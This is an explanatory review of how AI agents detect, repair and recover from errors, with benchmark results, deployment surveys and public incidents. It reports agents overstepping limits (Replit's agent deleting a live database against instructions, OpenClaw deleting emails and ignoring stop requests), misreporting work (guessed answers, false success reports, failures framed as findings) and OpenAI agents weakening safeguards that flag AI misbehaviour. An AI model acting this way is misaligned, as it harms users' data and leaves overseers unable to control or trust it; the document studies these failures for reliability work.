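Debating a different model can improve answers more than reflecting alone. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested Llama-3 and Gemma-2 on questions about culture. On their own, they scored 68.9% and 74.6% after three rounds of reflection. When they debated each other, they scored 79.7%, in about the time two rounds of reflection took. But the comparison did not include repeated sampling, and in Mirzaei's study, debate among copies of one model had no reliable advantage over repeated sampling.

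### Models trained to correct themselves

A model may fail to correct an error because the error is its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this blind spot by presenting the same error either as the model's own output or as someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the blind-spot rate, or how often models miss errors of their own that they can correct in other text, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the rate by 89.3%, to about 7%. The models could therefore correct most of these errors but did not start looking for them. A harness might reduce the blind spot by presenting an agent's draft as another agent's work, though these tests measured only whether models corrected errors placed in the text, not whether agents succeeded at whole tasks.

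Training can make models revise more often. *ReForm* (2025) trained a model to translate mathematical statements into a language that a computer can check, and to review its own translation. After reinforcement learning, the share of cases with two rounds of work rose from 12.0% to 25.7%. Some cases took four or five rounds, which the training examples had not included. *ReForm* attributes more faithful translations to this revision.

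This fits the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues, in which Qwen3 models trained to reason were not misled by their own earlier mistakes. The 2023 finding that models cannot correct their reasoning therefore does not apply to all current models. But even a model that is better at finding arithmetic mistakes cannot detect that a refund failed unless it receives information about the outcome.

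### Feedback that locates the mistake

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why general advice may not be enough. In its model, reflection works better than fresh attempts when the agent identifies the earliest wrong step. An agent that reviews only its newest steps can keep restarting from a point after that mistake.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of feedback on 536 failed runs. The runs were attempts at web tasks by three multi-agent systems, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

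| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 3 | 6.9% |
| Reflect on the failed answer and start again | 3 | 4.3% |
| Get advice from a critic agent and start again | 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.1% |

The system used a model and a set of fixed rules to find a suspicious step, based on signs such as repeated actions, broken constraints or unresolved errors. It then replayed the recorded run up to that step, added an instruction about the problem and let the agents continue. The replay kept the earlier steps the same, so a lucky new start could not explain the repair. The experiment does not show whether the choice of step or the instruction helped more. It also covered only failed runs, so it did not measure how often the method would disrupt a run that was going well.

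In one of the tasks repaired by simply starting again, the system guessed the answer. The agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but they could not get the data from the web pages. With reflection or a critic, the system reported that it could not determine the answer. In the plain rerun, it answered 30% based on general weather patterns, and the grader accepted it.

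*AgentDebug* also looks for the original error in a failed run. It sorts errors into faults of memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system, and gives the agent a correction for its next attempt. Its developers tested it on household tasks, online shopping and GAIA's research tasks, and report a 26% relative gain in task success, which would raise a 50% success rate to 63%. Their benchmark of annotated failures has 200 runs, according to ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*. On this benchmark, AgentDebug was 17% more accurate than the best earlier method at finding the faulty step. *AgentDebugX*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, describes a similar open-source tool that detects a failure, traces it to its cause, works out a recovery and reruns the agent. Targeted feedback therefore helps, but even the best method in Luan and colleagues' test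 left about 80% of the failures unrepaired.

Organizing the feedback also seems to help. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) built a list of an agent's typical failures from its own records. On a small set of software repair tasks, feedback based on the list led to 70% success, compared with 60% for free-form reflection. In *DENSE* (2026), structured summaries of earlier runs beat self-reflection on hard command-line tasks by 3.3 points for GPT-5.5 and by 6.7 to 10.3 points for three other models. But *DENSE* counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so a user would still need a verifier to identify the successful attempt.

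### Verifiers that read whole runs

Agents seldom notice their own mistakes unless an error message appears. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that made a mistake solved the task only 30.5% of the time and never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of cases. Without an error message, they noticed it in about one run in seven.

The researchers also asked leading models to judge whether a run contained a mistake. The models' results on 600 software runs give a and b for the retry formula. The last two columns assume that 70% of attempts are right and that the same rates apply to every retry.

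| Verifier | Right runs accepted (a) | Wrong runs accepted (b) | Accepted runs that are right | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 18% | 85% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 68% | 74% | 1.3 |

GPT-5.5 would improve the result considerably but also reject more than half of the correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 would reject few correct runs but miss most of the mistakes.

The small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on their labels is Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters. Because most steps are right, a verifier that always answers "correct" would score well on simple accuracy. On runs with a mistake, the main part of the training reward was therefore

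share of right steps accepted × share of wrong steps caught

This product is zero for a verifier that gives every step the same verdict.

Scout chose the best of several completed runs for each task. On 89 command-line tasks, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single run by Claude Opus 4.6. On 500 software repairs, its choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a single run by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gain was larger on command-line tasks, the kind that made up most of Scout's training data.

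Tools can also make a verifier more accurate. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge based on GPT-5.2 Codex could run programs and tests while it investigated failed runs. It agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another (κ = 0.83). Weaker judges too often attributed failures to the task instead of the agent, with plausible justifications.

An airline's agent could draft several plans and have a verifier choose one before it acts, since it cannot book five flights and keep only the best booking.

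### When starting again makes things worse

A harness that reruns an agent after a false alarm may replace a success with a failure. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times. More than half of the new attempts failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

The risk is greater when the first attempt has already changed something. Suppose the airline's agent requests a refund and the connection times out. The airline may never have received the request, or it may have paid the refund but its reply was lost. The traveller may get two refunds if the agent tries again, or none if it gives up.

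In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on tasks such as charging customers, sending emails and posting announcements. The test software deliberately caused faults and recorded what actually happened. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. They usually checked the records first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs.

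Checking whether a request went through does not prevent duplicates if the request is still on its way. The agent finds no record of it and sends another, and then the original arrives. The six leading models created duplicates in 56% of these runs. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying also created duplicates, nearly always because they had waited for the records to update rather than for the request to arrive.

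Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. The agent cannot tell a lost request from a delayed one. To finish the task when the request is lost, it must eventually send the request again. If the original was only delayed and arrives after the agent resends it, the action happens twice. Waiting before resending is safe only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

An idempotency key, a unique code that the agent attaches to its request, removes the problem. The service carries out at most one request with each code, so the agent can retry safely as long as it reuses the code. The table shows how often four models created duplicates.

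| What happened to the request | Ordinary tools | Keys available on every tool that needs them |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The request was delayed by 90 seconds | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Without special instructions, the models used keys in 98% of runs where keys were available. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off their first request or changed it on the second, for example by adding "-retry1". A harness could prevent both mistakes by managing the keys itself.

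Automatic retries by the harness are also risky without keys. When the harness repeated failed calls, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate action, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report would not alert the user to the duplicate.

### Recovery and undoing

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separated an agent's ability to do a task from its ability to recover. They ran each task with and without a fault, keeping everything else the same, and calculated

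recovery rate = runs that succeed both with and without the fault / runs that succeed without it

In the main test, the service carried out an action but its reply was lost. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of runs without this fault, but their recovery rate was only 46.7%. Simple retries caused duplicates in 53% of runs. Retries with keys still caused them in 45%, because keys work only if the service supports them, and only three of the 12 services did. On those three, the recovery rate was 100% and there were no duplicates.

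Which recovery method works also depends on when the fault occurs. If the connection fails before the service has changed anything, a retry is safe. When the fault came partway through a change, retries, keys and a local log of actions all failed on the tasks tested. If the fault comes after the change is complete, the agent needs a key or a way to check the result.

An agent cannot undo an action safely unless it knows whether the action happened. One method in *UndoBench* kept a log for reversing changes but could not query the service to find out what had happened or call a tool to undo it. It recovered about as often as simple retries (43.9% compared with 42.8%). Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, and others leave some harm even after a correction. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged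 twice.

### Which feedback is worth its cost

Outside information usually helps more than another round of reflection. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a 7-billion-parameter model did no better with reflection than with fresh attempts, and it wrote 2.5 times as much text when reflecting. Outside information can take as little as one tool call to get, such as a lookup that shows whether the traveller now has a Friday booking and a window seat.

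Keys add little overhead, but the airline has to build support for them into its refund and payment tools. Waiting instead was slower and less reliable in Li's test, where requests could be delayed by anything from 40 seconds to two hours. Waiting up to an hour before checking prevented duplicates in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. With keys, 92% of runs had no duplicates and the average run took about a minute.

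People are slower than programs, but they can resolve cases that an agent cannot. When agents in Li's test had no way to check an action, they asked a simulated operator in 87% of runs with a fault. The duplicate rate was 13%, compared with about 30% when agents could check the records themselves. The operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes, which real support staff might not manage.

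A customer's complaint can also be useful after the run. *SIRCA* (2026) starts from a user's negative feedback and works back through the trajectory to the original error. But the airline should not rely on complaints to catch incorrect refunds, since a traveller who receives too much money may not report it. The agent should ask which fee the traveller means before it requests the refund, because a key would prevent a second refund but not a refund of the wrong fee.

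## Evidence from agents in use

Evidence about agents doing real work comes from customer complaints, surveys of the people who build agents, researchers' analyses of usage records, and news reports or court rulings about a few failures. The requests and consequences are real, but there is seldom a known correct answer to check the agent's work against, and each source misses different mistakes.

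### What builders report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use or on trial, and on 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The main survey results cover the 86 systems that were in use or on trial. The data are from April to November 2025. Every question was optional, so some results come from far fewer than 86 answers.

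Of 60 systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Builders might want such a limit because an error becomes more likely as the number of steps grows. Under the p^n model, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. A person who checks the work every ten steps can also correct an error before the agent builds on it further.

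Only 31 respondents described how they check their agents' outputs. Of these, 74% relied on people, 52% on another model and 42% on fixed rules, and many combined methods. In the interviews, every team that used a model as a judge also had people review its work. Two of these teams send an expert the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The sample can reveal cases in which the judge was confident but wrong, which would otherwise be missed.

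Most of the designs were simple. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agent a fixed sequence of tasks. For example, one agent that prepares requests for medical insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

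The builders said they gave up some capability to keep control. They limited the number of steps partly because an agent may plan differently each time it runs. Fourteen teams used models without extra training because they would have to repeat the training for each new version. Even without extra training, an upgrade can break an agent's workflows, and one team had to keep old models running for this reason. A model with better test scores therefore does not necessarily make an existing agent more reliable.

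Teams also limited the harm an error could do. One agent that investigates outages can read the live system but not change it, and it writes bug reports for engineers to review. Of the surveyed systems, 52% mainly served a company's own employees and 40% served outside customers. Even the agents for outside customers usually assisted an expert who made the final check. The Princeton researchers argue that an agent that assists a person in this way can be useful with less reliability than one that replaces a person.

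The survey cannot show how often these agents fail. Teams usually measured success by the time an agent saved, and 15 of the 20 had no set of test tasks with known answers. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own networks and events on AI agents, and the 86 systems do not include abandoned projects. They describe the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates, and are now working on direct audits of deployed systems.

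### How people supervise agents

Usage records show how people use agents, rather than what builders report about them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and on nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies built on its models.

Half of all Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. METR's horizons measure how long a task takes a person, so they are not comparable with these times.

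A turn lasts until Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so a long turn is not necessarily successful and may consist of 40 minutes of repeated mistakes.

The records are more informative about supervision. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this pattern to people watching for trouble instead of approving every step. Some of the difference could also arise because people who had bad results early on may stop using the product before they reach 750 sessions.

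People most often interrupted Claude to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging after the experiments in which models guessed instead of asking, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

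Of the tool calls made by other companies' agents, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving every step of a long task is impractical.

Claude classified all these calls, and Anthropic could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, while customer service made up a few per cent at most. An agent that edits hundreds of files also adds more calls to the sample than one that makes a single refund. The 0.8% may therefore be a poor estimate for an airline.

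### Ratings from real sessions

Arena (2026), a company that ranks AI models, compares agents on users' own tasks, such as programming and financial analysis. Its Agent Arena had recorded 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models by 13 August 2026.

The signals Arena lists for each session are task success, users' comments on the work, recovery from tool errors and hallucinated tool use. Arena treats each part of the agent, such as the model, as a possible treatment, as in a medical trial, and estimates how much the choice of that part changes the signals. The comparison is fair only if people with difficult tasks are as likely to get one model as another.

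Arena's main score is called net improvement. In a ranking from autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored +20.35% at a median cost of $6.17 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored +13.72% at $0.75. GPT-6 Luna on its lowest setting scored −4.80% and cost one cent. Because the score can be negative, it isn't a success rate, and an airline couldn't use it to estimate how many of its customers would get the right booking.

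A user's friendly reply is also weak evidence that the agent succeeded. In Microsoft's example of the quiet hotel room, the guest had no reason to complain until check-in. A user could therefore praise an agent that failed a task but reported success. Signals such as tool errors avoid this problem because the harness records them directly, but a tool that accepts the wrong date produces no error.

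### Success without help, and success by an employer's standard

Companies that use agents for their own work can judge the results more closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. In the main figures, a task counts as a success if the agent completed it without human intervention. The table shows OpenAI's estimates, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

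| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success fell less with task length than it would under a constant hazard, where doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would then have become 21% on the longer ones, but the observed rate was 35%. In March, 23% would have become 5%, but the observed rate was 13%. The pattern fits a falling hazard, but it also fits a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Zhao showed for METR's data. A third possible explanation, which does not arise with a fixed set of tests, is that researchers give agents only the long tasks that suit them.

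Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The average therefore depends on what people delegate. An agent with these success rates would complete 52% of its tasks if they were split evenly between the two kinds, and 68% if four-fifths were monitoring. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise since March does not measure ability alone.

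Counting only unaided work also leaves out tasks that an agent completed with a little help. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over an earlier six-month period needed at least one human intervention. A researcher may still find an agent useful if it needs one correction in a day's work, but an airline that leaves its agent unattended would have nobody to make that correction.

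The research group Epoch AI set a stricter standard by having models' work graded on the criteria it would apply to an employee. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A person would still have had to reject or revise the work.

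One of the mistakes shows how an error can spread in ordinary office work. While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Each later step may have been sensible, but the failures came from a fault in the setup.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. However, Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task. Removing tasks that models can do makes a test more likely to show them failing, so the November result doesn't show that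 the models could do none of Epoch's work.

### Public incidents

Incident reports can show how a failure harmed a particular person. They are less reliable about the cause, because outsiders rarely see all the steps the agent took.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about a refund. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada later refused the claim.

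In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the argument that Air Canada was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers. Moffatt's screenshot documents the wrong answer. The chatbot misstated the policy even though the correct rule was one click away. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling does not show that a language model invented the rule. The case is also evidence of a wrong answer rather than of an agent at work, because the chatbot took no action on the booking.

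In July 2025, Replit's coding agent ran a command that deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

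The data disappeared after the agent chose an action that a standing instruction prohibited and the harness let it carry out that action on live data. Masad announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones, which addresses the agent's access to live data whether or not it follows instructions. According to Lemkin, the agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing data and hiding faults, though those claims rest mainly on Lemkin's own account. The agent's much-quoted statement that it had "panicked" is not evidence of a cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake can make up an explanation, as o3 did in Transluce's tests.

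In February 2026, Summer Yue, who leads alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing emails to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on Yue's real inbox the agent began deleting emails and continued after Yue messaged it from a phone to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to end the program.

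Yue posted screenshots of the exchange and said the much larger inbox had triggered compaction, which removed the instruction to wait. No independent reading of the full record has confirmed this explanation, but it is plausible because the experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues produced the same failure. If Yue is right, the memory stage failed, and the lack of a working stop command then made the damage worse.

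EconoTimes reports that OpenAI described, in an incident report of 20 October 2026, how two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. These changes could have made later failures harder to notice. The account comes from the company that built, ran and investigated the agents, so outsiders can establish less about this case than about Moffatt's C$650.

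### One run, several verdicts

Laboratory tests and field studies can give different results for the same run. Suppose the airline's agent moves the traveller to a Friday flight, assigns a middle seat and replies that everything is done. The traveller thanks the agent and discovers the middle seat only at the airport.

| Measure | How it would probably count the run |
|---|---|
| τ-bench | A failure, because the final booking is wrong |
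| Epoch AI's employee standard | A failure, because an employee would have had to get the seat right |
| OpenAI's estimate | A success without help, unless someone noticed the seat |
| Agent Arena's user feedback | A good sign, because the traveller thanked the agent |
| Anthropic's usage records | A turn that nobody interrupted |

High success rates in the field and low success rates in a benchmark can both be accurate, because the benchmark checks the booking itself, while most field measures depend on whether somebody noticed a problem.

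Field records and benchmarks also contain different kinds of tasks. Companies deploy agents for tasks they do well and withdraw them from the rest, so field records contain many tasks that suit agents. Benchmark designers look for tasks that some models fail, because a test that every model passes is of no use to them. The bank tasks in τ-bench are hard partly because Sierra wanted a test that could separate the leading models, and Epoch's removal of the chart task had a similar effect.

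People also repair errors before anyone counts them. Suppose an agent gets 80% of its cases right and a reviewer corrects three-quarters of the rest. Customers then receive correct work 95% of the time. A company that looks only at the finished work might conclude the agent is reliable enough to run alone. If it then removed the reviewer, the error rate in the finished work would rise from 5% to 20%. The survey by Pan and colleagues suggests this could happen widely, because so many of the systems it covered depended on people to check their outputs.

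News reports have the opposite bias. They tend to cover serious failures, such as a deleted database, and leave out minor ones, such as a middle seat. Moffatt's case became public only because Moffatt pursued a fairly small sum through a tribunal, and nobody knows how many other customers received the same wrong answer and gave up. Incidents like these also cannot give a failure rate without a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. They can show that a type of failure is possible outside the laboratory, and they can suggest experiments, as Yue's emails did.

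The field evidence is strongest where it agrees with a controlled test. The compaction experiment demonstrated the mechanism, and Yue's account shows that a real user can encounter it. The evidence on asking questions is harder to reconcile. Claude Code often stopped to ask, while models in the experiments with split requests usually guessed. This may be because Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, or because programmers are more willing to answer than airline customers, but the studies also used different models and tasks.

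An airline could measure its agent's failures without waiting for complaints by picking 200 finished conversations at random and having staff compare each request with the final booking and payment records. It could separately count corrections made by employees. If ten of the 200 were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 2% and 9%. The sample would include travellers who were overpaid and never reported it. Staff would still miss what a traveller meant but never said, such as which fee "last time" referred to, unless they also called some customers.
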